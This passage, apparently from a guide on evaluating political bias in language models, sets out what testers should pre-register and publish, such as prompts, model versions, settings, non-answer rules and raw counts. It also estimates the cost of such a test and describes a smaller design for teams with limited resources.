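The tester should choose the rule for the verdict before sending the first request, because a tester who has seen the counts can usually find a rule that produces a ranking. One strict rule is to rank two models only if the interval for their difference excludes zero and their worst-case bounds don't overlap. *Poli-Bias* finalised the analysis plans for its human study and one of its experiments before collecting the data, and published them.

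### What to publish

Other people can check the result only if the tester publishes:

- the exact text of every prompt, including the system prompt, the order and the labels, and the side assigned to each statement
- the full version name of each model and the dates of the runs
- whether the requests went through an API or an app, and whether web search or memory was on
- the temperature and any top-p or top-k cut-off, or a note that the provider's default applied
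- the reasoning setting
- the rule for detecting non-answers, and how often a person agreed with it
- the raw counts for every pair, wording and order, and preferably the replies themselves
- any ties to the companies whose models are in the test

Most of these items also appear in published guidance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends reporting the model version, the temperature, the prompts, confidence intervals and conflicts of interest. It also recommends that people spot-check refusals counted by a language model, because the model can make systematic mistakes. Kishore's checklist adds access dates, the rules for reading replies and the rate of unusable replies. The apostrophe problem that Kashif and colleagues ran into shows why reports should include the exact detection rule.

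Many studies leave out basic settings. In Libovický's table of 25 earlier studies that gave surveys to language models, the sampling method is marked with a question mark for seven and missing for one. *Poli-Bias* is a good example of fuller reporting. Its supplementary material includes the prompts, all the replies, the judges' assessments and the human ratings, along with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change to the files. It also fixes the exact version of each model, and all the models are open-weight.

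Publishing all the prompts lets developers train later models on them. ISED therefore suggests withholding part of a test, though in its view only withholding a large share would reduce the risk much. That advice suits a political test poorly, because readers need to see the pairs to judge where the tester has put the centre. A reasonable compromise is to publish all the pairs from a finished test and write new ones for the next.

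### The cost, and what a small team can leave out

Writing and checking the prompts for this design takes more effort than running them. People have to write 240 versions of the pairs and check that they are equivalent. If two checkers each spend five minutes on every version, the checking alone takes 40 person-hours. If a prompt is 300 tokens long, 2,400 runs require a model to read 720,000 tokens, and one-letter answers add almost nothing. Allowing 1,000 tokens of reasoning per run would add 2.4 million tokens of output.

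*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, acknowledges that outside testers often have few resources. It advises them to balance the number of questions and runs against their budget and to document every change they make to the procedure. The guide covers capability tests and excludes tests of how models tend to behave, but this advice applies to both.

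A small team should reduce the number of runs before the number of wordings. With four wordings per pair, two in each order, and three runs per wording, the test takes 288 requests per model. Under the same assumptions as before, its standard error is 3.6 points, compared with 4.2 points for 2,400 requests with one wording per pair. The team would need to write 96 versions instead of 240.

The smaller test is too imprecise to show much about individual pairs. Twelve answers in four wordings give a standard error of about 18 points for one pair, so the team should publish the counts for each pair but interpret only the averages. The test would probably miss a model that takes strong but opposite sides on different issues, because these would cancel out in the average.

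A team can also leave out extra conditions, such as other temperatures, other languages and a comparison with reasoning switched off, as long as its report limits its claims to the settings it used. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the identity of the person asking, and a team that can't do this for every pair could try it on a few. Balancing the order and counting the non-answers require no extra requests, so even the smallest test should do both.
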